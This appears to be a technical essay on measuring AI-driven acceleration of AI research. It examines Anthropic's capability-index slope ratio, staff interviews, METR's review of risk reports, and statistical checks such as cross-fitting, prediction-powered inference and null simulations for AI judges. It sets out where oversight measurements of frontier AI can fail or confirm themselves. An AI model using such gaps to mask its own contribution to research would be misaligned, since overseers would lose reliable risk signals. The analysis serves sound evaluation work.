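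$$\text{slope ratio}=\frac{\text{points gained per year after the breakpoint}}{\text{points gained per year before the breakpoint}}$$

A ratio of 2 means that the index is rising twice as fast as before. The ratio doesn't depend on the index having units, because multiplying every score by 10 would multiply both slopes by 10, leaving the ratio unchanged. The algebra doesn't make the measure circular either, because the fit doesn't use release dates, so the scores could have continued in a straight line.

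Anthropic tried each of the three systems before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios of later to earlier growth between 1.86 and 4.3. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, it went from 15.7 to 67.4. The earlier slopes are nearly identical, so almost all of the difference between these two ratios comes from the later slopes.

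### Moving the breakpoint

An invented example shows why the breakpoint matters so much. Suppose a developer releases a system every three months. The first five, A to E, score 100, 104, 108, 112 and 116, and the sixth, F, scores 126. Fitting ordinary least-squares lines, with the breakpoint included in both, gives:

| Breakpoint | Points per quarter before | Points per quarter after | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
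| C | 4 | 5.8 | 1.45 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 1.75 |
| E | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |

Every row uses the same scores, but the pace more than doubles only if the break is at E. Moving the break back to D adds an ordinary release to the later line, which makes the increase in pace smaller.

With the break at E, the later line has only two points, so the ratio depends heavily on F's score and release date. It would be 1.75 if F had scored 3 points less, and 1.25 if F had scored 126 but come out three months later. Release dates are partly business decisions, and for Mythos Preview even the choice of date is debatable. Anthropic's staff began using an early version 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6, but the company announced the system 61 days after that release. If the early version was already as capable as the final one, using the earlier date would make the last stretch of the line about three times as steep.

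Either breakpoint is reasonable. A break at the previous system tests whether the newest one is unusual, while an earlier break tests whether the pace has been rising for some time. Anthropic was right to report the range, but the range includes 2, the doubling its policy covers.

### From the index to capability

The index's faster rise at Mythos Preview may not reflect a faster rise in capability. Most of the benchmarks in the AECI are too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score depends heavily on a few hard ones. Ho and colleagues suspected that their original index overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Such an overestimate would change the slope ratio if it stretched only the top of the scale, but not if it stretched the whole scale evenly. In the example, if F's gain should have been 6.7 points instead of 10, the ratio with the break at E would be 1.7 instead of 2.5.

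Anthropic's error bars don't cover this possibility. They come from refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, so they show how much the score depends on particular benchmarks in the set. They are also probably too narrow. For a simple average, dropping a random fifth of the data produces a spread of only

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.8}{0.8}}=0.5$$

times the usual standard error. If AECI scores behave roughly like averages, the intervals should be about twice as wide. On the other hand, systems tested on the same benchmarks share some of their errors, so the gap between two systems may be more certain than either score.

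Anthropic considers its choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty. It used the ones it regularly tracks, and a company is likely to track the skills it is trying to improve. The internal and public scores also share few systems and benchmarks, so AECI scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. An outsider can apply the same method to public scores but can't check the published ratio.

Anthropic addresses the problem more directly in one of its own checks. It refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new system looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. Some false alarms are likely. In the example, if the true pace never changed but each score had a random error of about 2 points, the ratio for the newest system, with the break at the one before it, would exceed 2 about 13% of the time and almost never reach 4.3. Anthropic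 reports doing this check but not how often earlier systems raised a false alarm. It describes the ratio as relatively stable when it removed groups of benchmarks or systems, yet concludes that the size of the bend "varies significantly" across its stress tests. Even so, the existence of the bend may be robust.

A narrower index provides outside evidence that the jump was real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines results from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly test whether an AI system can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

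This is good evidence of a jump in cybersecurity, but Anthropic had already named that as a particular strength of Mythos Preview, so it is weaker evidence about capability in general. The two indices also share some sources. Four benchmarks account for much of the jump, and one of them is Anthropic's own, on which the company reported 100%. The cyber index's trend and newest scores come from the same fit, as they do in the AECI.

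Epoch AI found no benchmark that was still hard enough to measure how well models find flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. It looked instead at the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations, which was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to help companies search their code, so some of the increase came from searching harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, found only one minor flaw in it using Mythos Preview.

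### What later systems add

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and compared both models with its earlier trend. That trend, a line through its eight record-setting systems up to Opus 4.6, rose 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line, or less than a month ahead. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Anthropic had put the slope up to Opus 4.6 at 15.7 points a year when it announced Mythos Preview, so the baseline had also changed.

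Opus 4.7 is a useful test because a fault that raised the scores of all new systems should have raised its score too. It is less useful for detecting a stretch at the very top of the scale, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview. The result also fits an explanation that the blogger thezvi favours in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend because it is a larger system. But the result doesn't show whether AI is speeding up research, because staff had been using Mythos Preview widely only since late February, which left little time for it to contribute to Opus 4.7.

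Opus 4.7 also can't change the slope ratio, because it didn't set a record. Suppose F in the example is followed three months later by G, which scores 124, exactly on the old trend. Anthropic's rule would exclude G, and the ratio with the break at E would stay at 2.5. Including G would lower it to 1. The rule is reasonable, because a smaller system doesn't show the best that a developer can do. But under this rule, one very high score can keep the ratio high through any number of ordinary releases.

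Claude Mythos 5 set a record in June. Anthropic found that it was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview and concluded that progress was not accelerating further. Two systems equally far above a line suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The slope ratio does not reliably distinguish this from a faster trend. If G had scored 130, F and G would both be 6 points above the old line. The ratio would be 1.75 with the break at E, which looks like acceleration, and 0.82 with the break at F, which looks like a slowdown.

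In July, Opus 5 scored 162.1, against 161.3 for Mythos 5. Anthropic left it out of the ratio because the two scores are statistically indistinguishable. Including it would probably have made little difference and, if anything, would have lowered the ratio. However, Opus 5 was the first Opus system clearly above the old trend, which counts against the idea that only larger systems are ahead. If it was as far above the line as Mythos Preview had been, the Opus series gained about 8.5 points between April and July, when the old trend would have added 3.7. That is more than twice the old pace, though errors of a few points in each score could explain the difference. Opus 5 may also have learned from a larger system's outputs.

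Mythos 5.1 followed in September with 161.98, hardly more than Mythos 5 had scored almost three months earlier. The old trend would have added about 3 points in that time. Anthropic again found no sustained doubling of the pace attributable to AI. But it noted that its August risk report had expressed less confidence than earlier reports, partly because of "early signs of potential acceleration". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, could have requested an outside review but hadn't.

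These comparisons are rough because Anthropic refits the whole index for each report and uses different numbers of benchmarks. It scored Mythos 5 on 67 benchmarks, Mythos 5.1 on 46, and Opus 4.8, in May, on only 11, down from 25 for earlier launches. On those 11, Mythos Preview was 4.2 points ahead of Opus 4.7, close to the 4.5 implied by their distances from the old trend, so at least that gap seems fairly stable.

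The flat scores since June are a problem for how Anthropic uses the index. Anthropic argues that a straight trend rules out the danger, because AI can't be accelerating capability much if capability isn't rising faster. This works only if the index would have risen faster had capability accelerated. When several systems score within a point of one another and few benchmarks are hard enough to separate them, progress may have slowed, or the index may no longer be able to measure it.

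Even a perfect index could miss acceleration caused by AI. If AI doubled the pace of research while a shortage of computing power or good ideas halved it, the slope ratio would be 1. The proper comparison is with the progress Anthropic would have made without AI, and the old trend is only an estimate of that.

### Attributing the bend

Anthropic accepts that the cause of the bend at Mythos Preview can't be determined from the bend alone. It attributes the gains it could identify to human research, because the people responsible said in interviews that they had no significant help from the AI systems available at the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate publicly, because the research is sensitive. It says that external reviewers received more detail. The part of the card it refers readers to describes outside tests of Mythos Preview,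 but doesn't report what any reviewer thought of the explanation.

How much the interviews matter depends on the breakpoint. If the pace rose by a factor of 1.86, AI can't have doubled it unless something else was slowing progress. If the pace rose by a factor of 4.3, AI would have doubled it if it had caused a little under half of the increase on a logarithmic scale ($\ln 2/\ln 4.3\approx0.48$). In that case, the conclusion depends heavily on what a few employees told their employer.

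Anthropic gives three other reasons and describes all four as independent, but the others have little to do with what caused the bend:

- The bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so it can't show how much Mythos Preview will speed up later research. This is true, but earlier AI systems could still have caused the bend.
- Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which Anthropic thinks is too little to double overall progress. If so, weaker systems probably hadn't doubled it either, but this inference relies on the doubtful survey and conversion discussed earlier.
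- Several claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution looked less impressive once Anthropic investigated them. It admits that it followed up only positive claims, so it could find exaggerations but not contributions that everyone had overlooked.

The interviews probably establish who had the main ideas. They are less suited to detecting small amounts of AI help spread across many people's coding and experiments. Such help could let a team try more ideas even if none of those ideas came from AI. People can also misjudge it badly, as the developers did in the trial by Becker and colleagues.

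Nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of these interviews, but METR examined similar evidence about an earlier system, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

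Five employees initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Following up only on the high answers could lower the count but not raise it. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure on staff. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people and didn't follow up. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools.

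METR also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing researchers, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. It still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Because it judged Anthropic's published case inadequate, it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of automated research. METR had also seen AECI results privately, and they were part of the evidence that lowered its estimate of the risk. The review was not fully independent because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

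By November, METR attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. That estimate doesn't contradict the interviews about Mythos Preview, because it covers a later period when more capable AI systems were in use. It implies that AI contributed a factor of about 1.7, which is below Anthropic's threshold of 2, but the range around that factor extends above 2.

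## Checks that break the loop and what each one misses

Anthropic tested its slope ratio by dropping benchmarks, refitting the index at earlier dates and interviewing staff. Each of these checks could catch a different mistake, as could each of the checks on compute estimates, task times and AI raters. A check breaks a self-confirming loop only if it would probably fail when the estimator is wrong. Asking an estimator the same question again is the weakest check because both answers come from the same source. The strongest is a randomised experiment, which replaces the estimate with a measurement.

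### Asking the estimator again

A self-consistency check compares an estimator's outputs across prompts, samples or refits, so it can detect random error. If an AI system estimates that a task takes 40 minutes under one wording of the prompt and three hours under another, at least one estimate is badly wrong.

Evaluators often deal with this scatter by averaging, which can make a biased estimate look more trustworthy. Suppose a task takes people 60 minutes, and an AI system's estimates scatter around 90 minutes with a standard deviation of 30. The average of 25 estimates has a standard error of 6 minutes, so it will usually fall between 78 and 102. The evaluator becomes more confident in a figure that is about 30 minutes too high. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly objects that most evaluators who use AI judges either treat the judge's grades as the truth or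 average over prompts and samples, without estimating how often the judge is wrong.

A more elaborate check measures how much a judge's scores move when irrelevant features of the input change, then guarantees a limit on that effect. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) does this, but its guarantee covers only the biases that someone thought to measure, and the paper "makes no claims about absolute accuracy". For example, the scores of a judge that gave every answer seven out of ten would never move, but they also wouldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

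### Holding data out

Overfitting can be severe when there are few measured cases. Suppose an analyst has timed 20 tasks and predicts the times from ten features that have nothing to do with time. On average, her least-squares fit will account for 10/19, or about 53%, of the variation in those 20 times. On new tasks, it will do worse than predicting the average of those 20 times for every task.

Held-out data expose this, but setting aside half of 20 tasks leaves very few for the fit. Cross-fitting gets round the shortage:

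1. Divide the measured cases at random into, say, five groups.
2. Fit the estimator to four groups and use it to estimate the cases in the fifth.
3. Repeat until each group has been left out once.

Every case then has an estimate from a fit that never used its measured value. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the analyst must also keep the left-out group out of preparatory steps such as choosing settings. If she used all 20 tasks to pick the ten best features out of 500, and only then divided the tasks into groups, noise in the left-out tasks' measured values would still affect their estimates. Near-duplicate tasks cause the same problem. METR's tasks come in families, which is why Nguyen and Fithian held out whole families instead of single tasks.

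The choice of what to hold out determines which claim the analyst tests. Holding out tasks tests whether the estimator works on other tasks of the same kind. Holding out AI systems, as Ho and colleagues did when they compared their index with METR's horizons, tests whether it works for systems that weren't used to fit it. A random split makes this test fairly easy, because systems closely related to a held-out one are usually still used in the fit. Holding out a benchmark tests whether the estimator works on another kind of task. BRIDGE's comparison with Cybench times was roughly this kind of test.

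Testing on later dates is usually the hardest check and the most relevant, because people mostly want estimates for AI systems newer than the data. But a prediction can be right for the wrong reason. Suppose developers use ten times as much compute each year, which adds 12 points to a benchmark score, and better algorithms add another 6. A line relating score to compute will rise 18 points for each tenfold increase, and it will predict next year's systems perfectly as long as both trends continue. A developer who used ten times the compute with this year's algorithms would gain only 12 points, which no amount of held-out data from the same trend would reveal.

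Held-out data also keep any bias in their source. If the contractors who time tasks always take three times as long as the professionals an evaluator cares about, an estimator based on some of the contractors' times will predict the rest very well, but all its estimates will be three times too long for the professionals.

### Asking a different estimator

Two estimators that make unrelated mistakes will rarely agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement is evidence that the answer is right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far AI judges' mistakes are unrelated. Kohli gave nine AI systems from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

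If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of $k$ judges is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges like these could never raise the number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would have been expected to fail together on less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time.

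The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. The panel still has some use, because an evaluator without human labels wouldn't know which judge was best. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings, since people disagree about many of these pairs. But on the pairs that every judge got wrong, about half of the mistakes were contradictions found where most people saw none, which looks like a shared bias. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and one whose judges made independent errors.

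The figure of 2.2 comes from short language puzzles and may not apply to estimates of task times. Still, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both overestimated how long Cybench tasks take, so systems from different companies can share errors in time estimates too. A different kind of evidence, such as Claude Code's record of changed lines, is more useful than another AI judge.

### Measuring a random subset

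An evaluator who can measure a few cases can use them to correct the estimates for all the others. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. For an average, it amounts to

$$\text{corrected mean}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)$$

where $f$ is an estimate, $y$ is a measured value, $N$ is the number of cases with estimates only, and $n$ is the number of measured cases. The first term is the average estimate, and the second adjusts it by the average gap between measurement and estimate. Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator, and Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regression lines and other quantities.

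Suppose an AI system estimates how long 100,000 jobs take people, and the estimates average 90 minutes. An evaluator picks 200 more jobs at random from the same source, has the system estimate those too, and times people doing them. On average, the measured time is 20 minutes below the estimate, so the corrected average is 70 minutes.

If the 200 differences have a standard deviation of 60 minutes, the corrected mean has a standard error of about $60/\sqrt{200}$, or 4.2 minutes. The 100,000 estimates add almost nothing to this error because there are so many of them. The 95% interval runs from about 62 to 78 minutes. If the evaluator had ignored the estimates and averaged the 200 measured times, whose standard deviation is 100 minutes, the standard error would have been 7.1 minutes. Reducing it to 4.2 minutes with measured times alone would take about 556 jobs.

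The correction breaks the loop because the answer no longer depends on the estimates being right. If the AI system had doubled every estimate, the estimates would have averaged 180 minutes and the measured times about 110 minutes less, so the corrected mean would still have been about 70 minutes. A worse estimator makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on datasets by hiding most of the measurements and checking the answer afterwards. They needed 316 measured cases to establish a link between protein structure and chemical changes to proteins, compared with 799 without predictions. In a study of gene expression, they needed 764 cases instead of 900. In every application, treating the predictions as measurements produced an interval that missed the true value.

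When the estimates are poor, the plain formula can be less precise than ignoring them. If the estimates in the example were unrelated to the true times and also had a standard deviation of 100 minutes, the standard error would be 10 minutes, compared with 7.1 without them. A later version gives the estimates a weight between 0 and 1, so that useless ones have little effect. With the best weight and a very large number of estimates, the share of measurements saved is $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between estimates and measurements.

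This gives a practical way to interpret published correlations. Claude's estimates correlated at 0.46 with recorded ticket times on a logarithmic scale, so using them would save about 21% of the timings needed to find the average log time. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), an AI judge's scores correlated at 0.34 with human scores on 60 examples. The paper calls this agreement "practically meaningful", but it would save only about 12% of the human grading. The judge also scored 0.26 points too high on a ten-point scale, and with 60 examples the true bias could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.5 points.

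Very small samples cause a further problem because the evaluator has to estimate the best weight from the same few measurements. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, the weighted correction helps only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. That threshold is 0.07 with 200 measured cases but 0.58 with five, as for METR's longest tasks.

### Why the subset has to be random

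The method requires that the measured and unmeasured cases come from the same population, and that nobody used either set to build the estimator. Song and colleagues consider both conditions largely untestable from the data, so an evaluator has to ensure them through study design. Random selection ensures the first. If an evaluator breaks the second by fitting the estimator to the same 200 timed jobs, its errors on them will look too small and the interval will be too narrow. Cross-fitting avoids this problem, which Song and colleagues demonstrated with house prices predicted from satellite images.

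Measuring only the convenient cases is worse. Suppose 80,000 of the jobs are short, with an average estimate of 45 minutes, and 20,000 are long, with an average estimate of 270. The overall average is 90, as before. The evaluator can time only short jobs, which take 25 minutes on average, 20 less than estimated. She subtracts 20 minutes from every estimate and reports an average of 70. But if the long jobs take 400 minutes on average, the true overall average is 100. Her correction has made the estimate less accurate, and the standard error doesn't reflect this because it is calculated from short jobs alone. Claude's estimates for software tickets had the same pattern of errors, too high for short jobs and too low for long ones.

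Every case needs some chance of selection, but the chances don't have to be equal. An evaluator can time long jobs at a tenth of the rate of short ones if she then gives each long job ten times the weight. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that varying the rate saves the most when the AI judge is much better at predicting some kinds of case than others. Weighting can't correct for a kind of case that has no chance of selection. If nobody can time month-long tasks, the evaluator should limit her claim to tasks of the lengths she can time.

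Even a random sample of tasks can end up without measured times for the longest ones. People failed about half of the attempts on METR's longer suites, and they probably fail more often on the tasks that would have taken them longest. Song and colleagues find that when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, every method they tried is biased, including a plain average of the measured cases.

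Evaluators can also undermine random selection by picking cases they expect to look good. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a fixed script drew the sample, and the experts who checked it saw neither the AI judge's grades nor which AI system had written each answer. The script spread the sample evenly across the judge's grades so that rare grades would be well represented. As the paper notes, this means the agreement figures don't describe the whole benchmark. For example, if a judge passes 90% of answers and agrees with experts on 95% of those but only 60% of the rest, an evenly divided sample gives 77.5% agreement. The evaluator can reweight the results to recover the rate for the whole benchmark, which is 91.5%.

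### A limit on AI judges

A good estimator can save a lot of measurement, but the judges of the newest AI systems are often no better at the task than the systems themselves. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that such a judge can reduce the number of true labels needed by at most half.

In their setting, each answer is either right or wrong, and the judge marks it right or wrong. The evaluator has true labels for a random sample of answers and the judge's marks for as many as she likes. She wants an unbiased estimate of the system's accuracy and knows nothing about the judge's error rates except what the sample tells her. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the marks and the true labels, the judge can make her labels count for at most

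$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as many. Dorner and colleagues then show that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half of the time but no more often than the system is right. The factor is therefore at most 2.

Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge grades 90% of those answers correctly. In the best case, the judge catches all of the system's mistakes and errs only by marking right answers wrong. It marks 20% of the answers wrong, and half of those are right. The squared correlation between the judge's marks and the true labels is then $\rho^2=0.44$, so 100 true labels combined with the judge's marks give an estimate as precise as 180 true labels alone, however many marks the judge supplies. The gain is limited because the system fails so rarely that even a fairly accurate judge makes errors just as often.

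A judge can have a high agreement rate without providing any information about which answers are right. For example, 90% of this system's answers are right, so a judge that marked a random 90% of them right would agree with the true labels 82% of the time and have no average bias.

Uncorrected grades can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and the rest incorrectly. System A gets the same 80% right plus another 5%, and system B gets them right plus another 10%. Graded against the judge's answers, A scores 95% and B scores only 90%, because a system loses credit whenever it is right and the judge is wrong, which happens more often for B.

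Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible saving on two real benchmarks, one with multiple-choice questions and one comparing chatbot answers. The saving stayed below a factor of 2 except when leading systems judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of plain marks raised the factor a little, to slightly above 2 when Llama 3.1-405B judged a system 5% less accurate than itself.

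The limit assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit on the standard correction rises to 4. Some work is much easier to check than to do. For example, running tests on a program is easier than writing it. The theorem therefore gives less reason for pessimism about evaluations of such work than about evaluations of open-ended work such as research.

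Later papers relax other assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate, which could further reduce the number of labels needed if the limits are right. But limits that come from the judge's own past grades may bring the circularity back. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) combines a bias correction with a rule for choosing which comparisons to make. In one test with a Llama judge, the correction alone raised the share of top candidates found from 50% to 61%, and adding the selection rule raised it to 82%.

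*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares prediction-powered inference with corrections that model the judge's error rates. Both methods need a sample that people have labelled. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), evaluators can choose which AI systems to compare as results come in. Only an idealised perfect judge would remove much of the need for human votes, and the paper concludes that evaluators should keep collecting them.

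### Randomising the work

Measuring uplift on a subset of jobs requires choosing those jobs at random before work begins and having people do them without AI. This makes the study a randomised experiment, like METR's trials.

A company could use a small trial to correct a large set of estimates. Staff would describe each job before starting it, and would have to do a random one in twenty without AI. An AI system would then estimate the unaided time for every job from the description alone, and the company would use the errors on the jobs done without AI to correct the other estimates. The estimator shouldn't see the finished work, because work done with AI may look different, for example by containing more code. One hundred unaided jobs would determine the average (on a logarithmic scale) to within about 24% if the estimator's typical error were a factor of 3.

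The result of a randomised trial applies only to the people and tasks in it, and staff might withhold tasks, as developers did in METR's later trial. Chan and colleagues propose randomised trials as one measure of research automation, but they expect them to take much more effort than surveys or benchmarks. They suggest companies could also use trials to compare how much AI helps safety research with how much it helps other AI research. Staff surveys could address the same question, but less reliably.

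### Simulating a false assumption

One check is a null simulation, such as Kriegeskorte and colleagues' brain-imaging test on random numbers. An analyst generates data in which the assumption is false, runs the whole evaluation on them, and counts how often it still confirms the assumption. This frequency estimates the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and the frequency of confirmation in runs where the assumption is true estimates the numerator.

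Epoch AI has published its method for inferring compute from benchmark scores as a notebook that anyone can run, so an outsider could simulate the loop described earlier. A simple version would test the assumption that newer systems have no better algorithms than older ones:

1. Generate 40 older systems with known compute, whose scores rise by 12 points for each tenfold increase, with some random scatter.
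2. Generate 20 newer systems whose algorithms need ten times less compute for the same score.
3. Delete the newer systems' compute and infer it from their scores, using the line through the older systems.
4. Estimate the average algorithmic gain of the newer systems from their distance above that line.
5. Repeat with other gains, and with some or all of the true compute figures left in.

Apart from random scatter, the estimated gains would be:

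| True gain | All compute known | Half inferred from scores | All inferred from scores |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1× | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 10× | 10× | 3.2× | 1× |
| 100× | 100× | 10× | 1× |

The last column never changes, so an estimate of no progress from that analysis would not be useful evidence. Excluding the inferred figures, as Epoch AI advises, would restore the correct answer here. The analyst could also test the exclusion rule. If developers who disclose their compute had achieved a tenfold gain and an equal number who don't had achieved a thirtyfold gain, the rule would give a tenfold gain, although the average across both groups on a logarithmic scale is about 17-fold.

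Kohli used a simulation of this kind to estimate how accurate a panel of nine independent judges would have been. Each simulated judge had the real judge's error rates on easy, medium and hard pairs, but its errors were otherwise independent of the other judges' errors. The simulated judges' majority vote was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real panel. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among pairs of similar difficulty. This reduced the average correlation between judges from 0.39 to 0.06, and none of 10,000 shuffles reached the real value. Shuffling is often the easiest null simulation because the analyst doesn't have to invent any data.

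A simulation covers only the kinds of error that the analyst thought to include. If she added random errors to METR's task times, she would learn nothing about what happens when all the times are too long. She also has to include the discretionary steps, such as trying another breakpoint when the first gives an odd result. Those are hard to simulate unless someone has written them down.

### Committing in advance and labelling inputs

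Forecasters can remove much of their later discretion by registering a prediction, that is, publishing it with its grading rule before they know the outcome. A prediction that uplift will reach 1.9 by the end of 2026 should name the trial or survey that will measure it. It should also specify whether the grade will change if the forecasters later revise their estimate of the starting uplift. AI 2027's grade for uplift depended heavily on that choice.

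Registering a grading method in advance prevents people from choosing the most flattering one after seeing the results, but it doesn't improve the method they register. If forecasters commit to using their own estimate of uplift, and that estimate turns out to be biased, the grade will still be circular.

Readers also need to know which results came from a registered plan. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what AI judges need to see to notice errors, lists every run in a table with its judge, scoring method and whether the researchers had committed to it in advance, so readers can treat the unregistered results as more exploratory.

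Evaluators can also label each input with how they obtained it. Without labels, a measured time and an estimated time look identical in the same spreadsheet column. Epoch AI's database avoids this with a field for the estimation method.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) shows why labels are needed. It compares an AI judge's scores with reference scores for 54 code directories. Human experts scored 15 of them, and an AI system calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. As the paper acknowledges, the reported agreement is therefore mostly agreement with an AI system. A judge that matched the reference scores on 49 of the 54 directories would agree 91% of the time, but if all five mismatches were in the human-scored directories, it would have matched the experts on only 10 of 15.

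A useful label for an estimated input includes the method, the version of the estimator, and whether any AI system's results went into the estimate. The label should stay with every number calculated from that input, since a time horizon or a rate of algorithmic progress doesn't show what went into it. Where possible, evaluators should also repeat the analysis without the estimated inputs. Some results in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* rely on a small AI system that decides whether a judge's complaint refers to the right passage, so the paper similarly gives results that don't need that system and advises readers to rely on those. It also discloses that nobody audited the scoring decisions by hand.

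| Check | Error it reveals | Error it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency check | Random scatter and sensitivity to wording | A bias present in every answer |
| Held-out tasks, with cross-fitting | Overfitting | Bias in the source of the measurements |
| Held-out AI systems | Dependence on particular systems | A weakness that all AI systems share |
| Held-out benchmarks | Failure on another kind of work | A bias common to all the benchmarks |
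| Held-out later dates | A relationship that has changed | Two causes that keep growing together |
| Different estimator | Mistakes peculiar to one estimator | Mistakes that both make |
| Measured random subset | Average bias, whatever its cause | Faulty measurements and cases nobody could measure |
| Randomised experiment | Wrong guesses about work without AI | Differences between the trial and other people or jobs |
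| Null simulation | Confirmation of a false assumption | Kinds of error the analyst didn't simulate |
| Registration in advance | Rules chosen to suit the outcome | A biased rule chosen beforehand |
| Labels on inputs | Estimates presented as measurements | The size of the error in each estimate |
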